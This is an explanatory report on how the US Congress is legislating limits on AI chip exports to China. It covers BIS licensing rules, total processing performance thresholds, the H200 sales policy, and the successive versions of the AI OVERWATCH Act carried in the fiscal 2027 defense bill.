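# How Congress Legislates AI Chip Export Controls: Standalone Bills, the Annual Defense Bill and Funding Minimums

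## Who controls AI chip exports, and why Congress wants limits in law

Export controls on AI chips are the US government's limits on which advanced processors companies may sell abroad, to which buyers and on what conditions. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and they are used to train and run AI models. China is the main target. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets nearly all of these limits by regulation and can change them without a vote in Congress. In 2025 and 2026 the executive branch changed them several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. Members of both parties responded with bills to write some of the limits into law, and by 9 December 2026 a package of those bills was on a fast track, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track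 after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

### A power that Congress delegated

The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", but Congress has handed most of its control over exports to the executive branch. The modern system began in 1940, when Congress authorized the president to control exports of military equipment. It added civilian goods in 1942. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, traces what followed. A 1949 act set up the first comprehensive peacetime system, and that act and its successors had expiry dates. From the 1970s Congress often let the authority lapse, and presidents kept the controls in force by invoking emergency powers. Apart from a ten-month renewal in 2000 and 2001, the system depended on those powers from 1994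 until 2018.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed in that year's defense bill, restored the statutory basis for export controls. It gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. Earlier export control laws had expiry dates, so administrations had to ask Congress to renew them, although emergency powers softened the consequences of a lapse. ECRA has no expiry date. Members who object to how a president uses the power must pass a new law, which the president can veto.

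Congress is entitled to write such limits into law. Khawam (2026) argues in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that doing so would not trespass on the president's foreign affairs powers, because the president's authority over dual-use exports comes from statutes. Congress also set a precedent concerning China in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999, which reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved them from the Commerce Department's jurisdiction to the State Department's, reversing an earlier loosening of controls.

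### How BIS controls a chip

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items. Each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control, such as national security or regional stability. The most advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090.

An item's entry on the list and its destination together determine whether the exporter needs a license, so a listing alone does not stop a sale. BIS can also require a license because of who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do, even for goods that are not on the list.

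When an exporter needs a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which is the standard officials apply to the application. Under a presumption of denial, officials start by assuming they will refuse, and some lawyers describe this policy as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts with no fixed starting point. The license requirement is the same under both policies, so a reader cannot tell from the control list alone whether China can buy hundreds of thousands of a chip or almost none.

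The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review applications too, but Congress has no part in the process. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats one that doesn't respond in time as having no objection. Disputes can go through three interagency committees, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries, and then to the president. The committees must finish within 90 days of an application's registration, but the president has no deadline.

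The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the list entry, the license requirement and the review policy by issuing a rule. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments before a rule takes effect, but ECRA exempts export controls from that procedure. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 chip, took effect the day it was published.

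BIS can use the same freedom to tighten controls. On 19 November 2026 another rule took effect on publication, followed by a 60-day comment period. It added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also requires a license for chips bound for data centers anywhere in the world that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS may not have written the rule itself. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. A statute that constrains only BIS would therefore not cover other parts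 of the government that help make these rules.

### Measuring a chip's power

To write a limit, officials or legislators need a number. US export rules mostly use total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation**

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each value in a calculation. The regulatory formula counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them because each step contains two operations, which gives the same result as counting the operations directly. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

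Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip does about twice as many operations, each with half the bit length, so the score is about the same. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot bring a chip under a threshold by quoting its speed at a different precision.

The score leaves out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which matters a lot when a finished model is answering users. Rules can therefore add a separate limit on memory speed. They can also limit performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size.

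When an export threshold is published, chip designers can build products that fall just below it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes an example. BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022. Nvidia then produced the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS closed that loophole in 2023, partly by using total processing performance and performance density as criteria. Nvidia then released the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer cores but strong memory bandwidth.

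### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration began with the H20, announcing in April 2025 that it would block sales of the chip to China by requiring licenses. It reversed that decision in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds going to the government.

On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25 percent payment. AMD could sell its MI325X on the same terms.

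The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids any fee in connection with a license application. The administration therefore collects the payment through a 25 percent import tariff, which it charges when the chips, made in Taiwan, enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds arguments for and against the legality of this arrangement. Defenders can argue that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use, and that it would not apply to a chip made in the United States. Opponents can reply that the proclamation exempts most domestic uses, and that the China-bound chips would probably never enter the country if BIS did not require testing there.

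Courts may never decide whether the executive has the power to make such arrangements. It is unclear who has standing to sue, and the chipmakers have little reason to, since they could lose their licenses if they defeated the tariff. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress's response may settle the question in practice.

BIS put the sales policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with what this account calls the H200 rule. For exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. At about 15,800 the H200 fits comfortably. Applicants must meet a long set of conditions:

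- They must certify that American customers will face no delays and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from chips for the US market.
- The chips may not go to military users or for military purposes, and the buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm the specifications of every shipment before export, though it may do so by testing a sample.
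- Total exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

The last of these is a looser limit than it sounds. BIS measures it in aggregate TPP from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so every American sale up to that date raises the allowance. Khawam estimates that it would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

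Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave the same committee the first official confirmation that shipments had begun. According to the legislative news service Legis1, he described the quantity as very small, although BIS had by then approved licenses worth roughly $10 billion.

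The scale of the approvals became clear only in November, when the committee released licensing records. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million for which exporters had sought permission, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee said BIS granted these approvals within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent was to get 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. Both appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The H200 rule's certification uses BIS's own definitions of a military user and does not refer to the department's list.

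The records don't show how many of the approved chips reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter it reported in November. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast. The executive branch kept discretion over the licenses throughout. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. If they are right, case-by-case review left room for that kind of pressure, which a statutory prohibition would not.

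### The arguments for and against selling

David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, made the main argument for sales. He argued that China will have AI systems regardless, and that the United States is better off if they run on American chips because Washington then keeps leverage over a supply Chinese developers need. In his view, refusing to sell would send those customers to Chinese makers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which would gain market share while American firms lost revenue. The White House applied similar reasoning in September 2025 to a chip provision in the Senate's defense bill. According to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, the administration feared that extra burdens would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers, particularly Chinese ones.

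Officials also gave commercial reasons. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controls should change as technology does and that conditional H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

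There is evidence that controls push Chinese buyers toward Chinese products. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes firms replacing imported chips with domestic ones, partly to protect themselves against future restrictions. It cites a projection that domestic suppliers would hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Government pressure and better Chinese products also contribute, so the controls only partly explain that figure.

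Critics object first to the number of chips being sold. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's lack of advanced chips the central bottleneck keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. On that view, selling China hundreds of thousands of H200s relieves the one shortage that American policy had created. The sales may also worsen a shortage in the United States. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that H200s compete with the best American AI chips for at least one of three scarce inputs (advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging), so production for China would very probably reduce the supply for US customers.

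Critics also doubt that the conditions can be enforced. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security expect serious difficulty verifying the certifications, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks no policy of selling AI chips to China can be both enforceable and safe, and would ban the exports entirely. Some former officials object to the bargain itself. They think Washington should have kept refusing, as it long had, to trade national security controls for commercial concessions.

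Much of the disagreement is about whether an American chip sold in China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. McGuire says Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so every imported chip adds computing power. The administration is concerned with what Huawei could become in the longer term if it had a captive home market. Both arguments can be true over different periods, which is partly why the dispute has been hard to settle with data.

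Beijing's conduct gives neither side's argument much support. It told companies to avoid the H20, citing security concerns, then had them pause H200 orders, and later gave conditional approvals while reportedly requiring them to buy domestic chips alongside the imports. China does not appear to be growing dependent on American chips, since it rations them to protect its own industry, and the Congressional Research Service notes that self-reliance is already Chinese policy. But the rationing also kept imports far below the volumes critics feared for at least the first half of 2026. McGuire reads the reluctance as a negotiating tactic, and the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that sellers, at least, expected strong demand.

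A member of Congress can want a statute without resolving this. The H20 went from permitted to blocked and back to permitted in about four months, and the far more powerful H200 was permitted before the end of the year, all without a vote in Congress. According to Khawam, the administration treats chip restrictions as a flexible tool of trade policy. That flexibility is useful in negotiations with Beijing, but the bills would take it away. The AI OVERWATCH Act, for instance, would forbid licenses for the most powerful chips and give Congress a chance to block sales of others.

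### Bills, the defense bill and money

The bill that carries a limit of this kind into law is called its vehicle. It can be a standalone bill, which deals only with its own subject and has to win committee attention and floor time by itself. The committee responsible for the subject, called the committee of jurisdiction, normally handles it first. For dual-use export controls, that is Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. Alternatively, sponsors can attach the limit to a larger bill that Congress is going to pass anyway, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Either way, both chambers must approve the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto.

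An authorization law, the kind named in that title, creates or changes a program, sets its rules and may state how much money Congress intends it to have. The money itself normally comes from an appropriation, a separate law that lets an agency draw funds from the Treasury, usually for a single fiscal year. The appropriations committees write those bills, while other committees write export control policy.

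At the July hearing, Kessler defended BIS's request for $450 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of $215 million, which he said would pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers. Even if Congress endorsed the full amount in an authorizing law, BIS couldn't use it to hire anyone until an appropriations act provided the funds. The NDAA works the same way even for the Pentagon, whose money comes through a separate defense appropriations act. An export provision in the NDAA can bar BIS from issuing a license from the day it takes effect, and the prohibition lasts until it expires or Congress repeals it. But funding for the inspectors who would catch smugglers has to come from a different bill, usually a new one each year.

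## Writing a minimum restriction that the executive cannot relax

To stop BIS from loosening chip controls, Congress has to set a minimum level of restriction that the executive may exceed but not go below. A bill can either ban licenses outright or allow them with conditions, such as requiring BIS to certify certain facts to Congress before issuing one, or giving Congress time to vote a sale down. Other choices matter nearly as much: what happens to licenses BIS has already issued, whether BIS can change the technical thresholds, whether the president gets a waiver, and when the limits expire. A careless choice on any of these can give the executive back the discretion to loosen controls.

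The AI OVERWATCH Act contains nearly all of these devices in one version or another. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it as H.R. 6875 on 18 December 2025, ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales (US House of Representatives, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2025). He said Congress should oversee sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries just as it oversees arms sales (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025). Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on 30 April 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren (US Senate, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). The Senate bill is stricter than Mast's original in most respects, but it lacks his procedure for blocking individual sales.

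### Which chips count

S. 4456 sorts data center chips into two tiers. A covered chip may go to a country of concern only under a license that BIS has certified to Congress. A restricted chip is a covered chip that is more powerful or newer, and BIS must refuse every license for it. The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The secretary of state may add others from an existing list of countries under arms embargoes.

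A chip is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

- BIS classifies it under 3A090 or a related entry, or it is substantially similar to a chip that BIS classifies there.
- Its TPP is at least 4,800.
- Its TPP is at least 2,400 and its performance density (TPP per square millimeter of chip) is at least 1.6.
- Its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 3.2.
- Its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) is at least 1,100, or the two add up to at least 1,700.

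A covered chip is also restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. Much lower thresholds apply to chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, which are restricted if they meet any of the three processing tests for covered chips, the first of which is a TPP of at least 4,800.

The bill takes its definitions of TPP and performance density from the 3A090 entry as it stood on 1 January 2026, so a chip that meets the numerical tests stays covered even if BIS rewrites the formula or deletes the entry. Any chip BIS adds to 3A090 is also covered automatically, so BIS can use its list to tighten the statutory limits but not to loosen them.

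Here is how the tests apply to three Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications, and to an invented one.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Tier under S. 4456 | Result for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Covered, because of its memory | License possible after certification |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Covered | License possible after certification |
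| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Restricted | Denial |
| Invented chip launched in 2027 | 5,000 | any | Restricted, because of its launch date | Denial |

The H20 falls below every processing threshold. Its TPP is just under 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 is just under 3.2. Only the memory test covers it. The H200's performance density is about 19, so it stays below both limits for restricted chips.

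BIS would have to refuse to license the hypothetical chip but could still license the H200, which has more than three times the processing power. Khawam explains that the drafters accepted this oddity to stop chipmakers from designing new products to fall just under a threshold. If Nvidia cut a Blackwell chip down to a TPP of 18,000 and launched it in 2027, for example, the chip would be under the 21,000 limit, but the launch date rule would still bar it.

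That rule has two gaps. It uses only the processing tests, so a new chip like the H20, with modest processing power and fast memory, would be covered but not restricted. Such chips are well suited to running finished models. The H200 rule does cap memory bandwidth, so on this point S. 4456 gives BIS more freedom than its own regulation does. The bill also doesn't define when a chip is "first marketed for sale", so a company could add memory to an old chip, rename it and argue that the product had been on the market for years.

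The bill excludes chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. At the committee's January meeting on the bill, Mast said he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for the Xbox, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Because the exclusion depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets the chip, the act would not cover a Chinese buyer that filled a server room with gaming cards, although BIS's ordinary rules might still apply.

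### The license requirement and the ban

For both tiers, S. 4456 requires a license whenever the recipient is in a country of concern, has its headquarters there or has a parent company headquartered there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The bill also forbids general licenses, which would let BIS approve a whole class of sales at once. But it sets no maximum quantity, so a single license could still authorize 100,000 covered chips. The H200 rule, by contrast, ties the total to American sales.

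The ban on restricted chips has no presidential waiver and no expiry date. It is the hardest provision for the executive to avoid, because BIS has no discretion in applying it. An official who wanted to approve a Blackwell sale would have to show that the chip was not restricted, wait until BIS could change the thresholds, or ask Congress for a new law.

Waivers can undo a rule of this kind. The Arms Export Control Act, the main statute on weapons exports, lets the president skip congressional review by certifying an emergency, as the first Trump administration did in 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia. Khawam thinks the chip bill doesn't need an emergency clause. The arms law covers friendly countries that might urgently need weapons, while the chip ban covers only adversaries, and he sees no plausible emergency that would require sending advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran.

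Neither the ban nor the license requirement in S. 4456 covers computing that a Chinese company rents. Both apply to the export, reexport or transfer of a chip, and a company that rents time on chips in a Japanese firm's data center in Japan never receives one. BIS's November 2026 rule closed part of this gap. The December 2026 text of the defense bill would also require the Commerce Department to set a license requirement for remote access, according to Chris McGuire, who is quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Without that statutory duty, BIS could withdraw its November rule as quickly as it issued it.

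One clause limits the executive's power to tighten controls. It exempts "trusted" American companies from certain license requirements when they send covered chips to their own data centers abroad, outside Macau, Hong Kong and the arms-embargoed countries. The exemption is meant to help American cloud companies win business in friendly countries. To qualify, a company must keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States, check its customers and undergo yearly audits or attestations. Investors from countries of concern may own no more than 10 percent of the company. If BIS later decided that China was gaining access to computing power through such a data center, it could revise the standards for trusted companies, but it could not simply bring back the license requirements that the statute had lifted.

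### What BIS must certify

Before it approves a license for a covered chip, BIS must send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees and then wait at least 30 days. The committees learn the quantity, the final user and all the license conditions. S. 4456 also makes BIS certify that:

- the sale has verifiable and enforceable safeguards ensuring that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly;
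- the sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including American buyers' supply of chips and of components such as high-bandwidth memory;
- it will not harm US technology leadership or the US advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power;
- it will not harm US national security.

BIS must attach the analysis behind each statement, and the director of national intelligence can add a dissenting assessment of the sale's effect on American AI leadership.

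An official who took these tests literally could approve very little. The first certification requires, in part, that the government have no information suggesting the buyer supports China's military, and Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The computing power test is even stricter, because any imported chip adds to China's total unless it replaces a Chinese chip of equal power. Whether a sale passes therefore depends on whether imports replace Chinese chips, which supporters and critics of the sales still dispute.

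But BIS writes the certification, and Congress has no power to reject it as untrue. Courts would probably not review it either, because ECRA exempts decisions made under the act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. An administration determined to allow sales could sign the certification and wait 30 days. The clause would, however, prevent secret approvals. In 2026 BIS approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, and the scale became public only in November. Under S. 4456, two committees would have seen each license a month before BIS issued it.

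Sponsors changed the certifications from version to version. H.R. 6875 would have required BIS to certify that there were enough key components to meet all American demand, which is nearly impossible during a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. S. 4456 would require only that the sale not harm supply. The version included in the Senate's defense bill in July 2026 changed the test applied to the buyer. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Commerce Department would certify that exports do not undermine US supply or divert factory capacity, do not violate "existing end user or use controls" and do not facilitate unauthorized remote access.

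The July text's reference to existing controls weakens the minimum restriction. If the text works as Banks summarized it, BIS would certify that a sale complies with BIS's own definitions, which BIS can rewrite without notice. S. 4456 instead writes its standard for the buyer into the statute. The July text's remote access test, however, covers a risk that the S. 4456 certifications do not explicitly mention.

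### Old licenses, the freeze and the strategy

S. 4456 would terminate every license that BIS issued before enactment for covered chips going to countries of concern. If the law applied only to future licenses, chipmakers could keep shipping for years under old ones. The termination would cancel whatever part of the 2026 approvals Nvidia and AMD had not yet shipped. Chipmakers could get around it by shipping before enactment, because weeks or months can pass between a bill's first votes and the president's signature, and the bill does nothing about chips already in China.

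S. 4456 would require BIS to deny all licenses for covered chips, including the H200, from enactment until 14 days after the secretary of commerce gives Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". During this freeze, BIS would have to reject each application within one business day, so sellers would have to apply again after it ended. H.R. 6875 had the freeze but not the one-day deadline, so BIS could have let applications accumulate and decided them together when the freeze ended. With the 30-day wait after certification, BIS could issue its first new license under S. 4456 no sooner than about 44 days after Congress received the strategy.

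The strategy must cover some of the factual questions in the dispute over sales: whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, how the two countries' output compares for 2026 and 2027, and what China's AI developers could do with Chinese chips alone. H.R. 6875 assigned the assessment of Chinese production to the director of national intelligence. S. 4456 assigns the whole document to the secretary of commerce, in coordination with the director, so the department that wants to allow the sales would write the analysis of whether they work.

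S. 4456 sets no deadline or standard for the strategy and doesn't require Congress to approve it. If the administration never delivered a strategy, the freeze would never end, so the bill guards against neglect and delay. But an administration eager to allow chip sales could submit a thin document in the first week, and the freeze would end two weeks later.

### Keeping the thresholds fixed

BIS could defeat any ban by raising the thresholds that define a restricted chip. S. 4456 prevents this for 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress. After that, BIS may add or change thresholds by publishing a notice if the change does not harm national security and a majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body of licensing officials, approves it. The Commerce Department must also consult the two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy at least 30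 days beforehand.

H.R. 6875 would have fixed the thresholds for only 18 months, after which changing them would have required only the majority vote. The later conditions are stricter but still leave the decision to the executive branch. The members of the Operating Committee work for departments whose heads the president can dismiss, and consultation gives Congress no veto.

Under S. 4456, BIS could not change the thresholds until two years after the administration delivered the strategy, which gave the administration a reason to deliver it early. If the bill had become law in December 2026 and the strategy had arrived the same month, BIS could have changed the thresholds in December 2028, a few weeks before the presidential term ends on 20 January 2029. If the strategy had arrived after 20 January 2027, BIS could not have changed the thresholds before the term ended.

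Fixed thresholds can also become outdated, because chips improve quickly. By 2029, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 may be cheap and mass-produced in China, and refusing to sell it would then do little for American security. BIS can still tighten controls during the fixed period through its own list and license decisions, but it cannot drop a limit that no longer serves a purpose.

### Letting Congress block a sale

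Mast borrowed his review procedure from the Arms Export Control Act. Since 1976 that act has required the executive to notify Congress, usually 30 days before a major arms sale, and Congress can use the time to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Under H.R. 6875, BIS could not issue a chip license if Congress enacted such a resolution within 30 days of receiving the certification.

The word "enacted" leaves Congress very little time. Both chambers must pass the resolution before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president took all ten, Congress would have to pass the resolution in less than three weeks and still have time to override a veto before the thirtieth day.

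H.R. 6875 made a vote likely. It applied the Senate's special procedure for arms sale resolutions, which lets supporters force a resolution out of committee and onto the floor. In the House, it gave priority to any resolution that the responsible committee had approved. In June 2026, Mast offered a revised text for the House defense bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which omitted both procedures. Under that text, party leaders could block a resolution by never scheduling it, and 41 senators could stop it with a filibuster.

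The June text also appears to contain a drafting error. If BIS sends a certification between 10 July and 7 September, when members are usually away for part of the time, the bill doubles the waiting period to 60 days but leaves Congress only 30 days to enact a resolution stopping the sale.

S. 4456 has no resolution procedure, but this matters less than it seems. Congress can always pass a law against a particular sale. After Mast's text lost its procedural shortcuts, it added little to that power except a month's notice, which the Senate bill also provides.

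Opponents of the review model can point to its record on arms sales. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has blocked a sale. The president's veto is the main obstacle. In 2019, both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. A president who wants to sell chips would presumably veto a resolution against those sales too.

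Khawam replies that counting resolutions misses most of the oversight. The State Department tells the responsible committees about a proposed arms sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and question who will use the weapons. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a hold, the department generally doesn't send the formal notice until the two sides settle the dispute. Sales that the executive changes or drops at this stage don't appear in the count of failed resolutions. Both branches have kept the practice because the executive avoids a public quarrel that might embarrass a foreign partner, and Congress gets a say without holding a vote.

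The reply is persuasive about arms sales but much less so about chips. No law requires the State Department to respect a hold. In February 2025 the administration overrode one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in sales to Israel, and Congress had no remedy except another resolution. No version of the AI OVERWATCH Act creates an informal stage, and Khawam doubts that one would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose. Without an informal stage, committee staff would have 30 days to judge a complicated transaction they had never heard of.

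The remaining check on the executive is publicity. The notice goes only to the committees, but members can talk about what they learn, and the administration would lose some political support with each controversial sale. It is hard to say how much this would deter anyone. The November disclosure of BIS's approvals came after the fact, so it is little evidence of how BIS would have acted if Congress had been watching each license.

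### How the ban came to last 18 months

H.R. 6875 had a single tier and did not ban any chip outright. Once the freeze ended, a president could have allowed the sale of Blackwell chips to China by certifying the sale and surviving a vote.

The ban appeared in the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 21 January 2026. Roll Call reported that Mast replaced his bill with a substitute that he said drew partly on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration. The substitute created the restricted tier. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, and his colleague Sydney Kamlager-Dove supported it after an amendment that would prohibit sales for two years (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House*, 2026). The two years are probably the period when the thresholds are fixed. In Khawam's account of the January text,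 the ban has no end date, but BIS can redefine which chips are banned 24 months after the strategy.

The substitute drew partly on the administration's own policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes the bill as codifying national security requirements from the H200 rule, and the restricted tier begins at the rule's upper limit, a TPP of 21,000. So for older chips, the ban mostly covered products that BIS was already refusing to license. But it took away the president's freedom to change that policy later, which he may well have wanted to keep, since he had reversed himself on the H20 within months.

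S. 4456 and Mast's June amendment both kept a ban with no end date. The 18-month period first appeared in the Senate's July defense bill text. Banks then presented the act as affirming Trump's policy of withholding the most advanced chips and extending it for 18 months. His December release, published by WBIW as *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), changed this to "at least 18 months". Banks did not explain in either release why the ban had been shortened. The reason may be that a temporary ban that matches current policy is easier for a White House to accept than a permanent one.

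The December text is part of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the defense bill that negotiators released on 8 December. The table compares it with the earlier versions. The entries for the last two rely on Banks's summaries, which may leave out provisions.

| Version | Ban on restricted chips | Vote to block a sale | Thresholds fixed for |
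|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875, December 2025 | None | Yes, with special procedures | 18 months after the strategy |
| House committee text, January 2026 | Yes, no end date | Yes | 24 months after the strategy |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | Yes, no end date | No | 24 months after the strategy |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Yes, no end date | Yes, without special procedures | 24 months after the strategy |
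| Senate defense bill text, July 2026 | 18 months | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| Negotiated defense bill, December 2026 | At least 18 months | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

The resolution of disapproval was probably dropped from the December text. Banks's own bill never had it, and his summary of the final version repeats the July list almost word for word: the ban, certification, individual licenses and the strategy. Shepardson and Freifeld write that the package would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, but that could describe certification alone. Banks's lists also omit the termination of old licenses and the freeze. If those provisions are gone, BIS's 2026 approvals for the H200 would remain valid.

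An 18-month ban would end before the current presidential term does. If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026 and the ban began that day, it would expire on 20 June 2028. His term ends on 20 January 2029, so he could approve the blocked sales during his last seven months in office. With the same start date, a 24-month ban would end one month before his term does, so Congress would need a ban of at least 25 months to cover the rest of the term.

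Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act in early December 2025, days before Trump announced the H200 sales. It would have required the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to deny licenses for any AI chip more powerful than those China could already buy. The H200 was well above that level, so the bill would have stopped H200 sales, which the AI OVERWATCH Act only makes conditional. Thirty months from December 2026 would run to June 2029, five months into the next presidency. Because the bill relied on denial alone during that period, it provided for no certification by BIS or review by Congress.

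If the ban expired, BIS's regulations would still require a license to sell the chips to China, and BIS could refuse to grant one. But Nvidia could plan around a known expiry date, and by mid-2028 the chips it would want to sell will be much more advanced than Blackwell. The date would give supporters of the ban a fixed occasion to renew it, but they would need both chambers to pass the renewal and the president to sign it.

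### Whether the bill takes too much from the president

Some of the bill's opponents say it invades the president's authority. Khawam reports that when one of them wrote on social media that the bill was an assault on presidential power, David Sacks replied "Correct". The objection is weak as a constitutional claim, because Congress delegated the licensing power and can narrow it.

The specific mechanisms also have solid legal support. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one chamber cancel an executive decision without sending anything to the president. A joint resolution of disapproval avoids this problem because it passes both chambers and goes to the president like any other bill. The procedure for disapproving arms sales works the same way, and no court has struck it down. A requirement to report to Congress and wait does not overrule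 the executive. Flat export bans have precedent in the Arms Export Control Act, which bars munitions exports to state sponsors of terrorism but lets the president waive the ban when a transaction is essential to national security. None of the versions makes a committee chair's hold legally binding, which would raise the same problem as the legislative veto by letting part of Congress overrule the executive.

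The better argument for presidential discretion is practical. Khawam, who defends the bill's constitutionality, would still prefer review to a ban for the most powerful chips. A ban reflects the threat as Congress saw it when it voted, and inertia can keep it in force after the reasons for it are gone. Under a review procedure with informal holds and no emergency waiver, an administration could learn privately that Congress objected and quietly withdraw the sale. Khawam adds that a limit timed to come up for revision as a particular president leaves office signals distrust and invites resistance.

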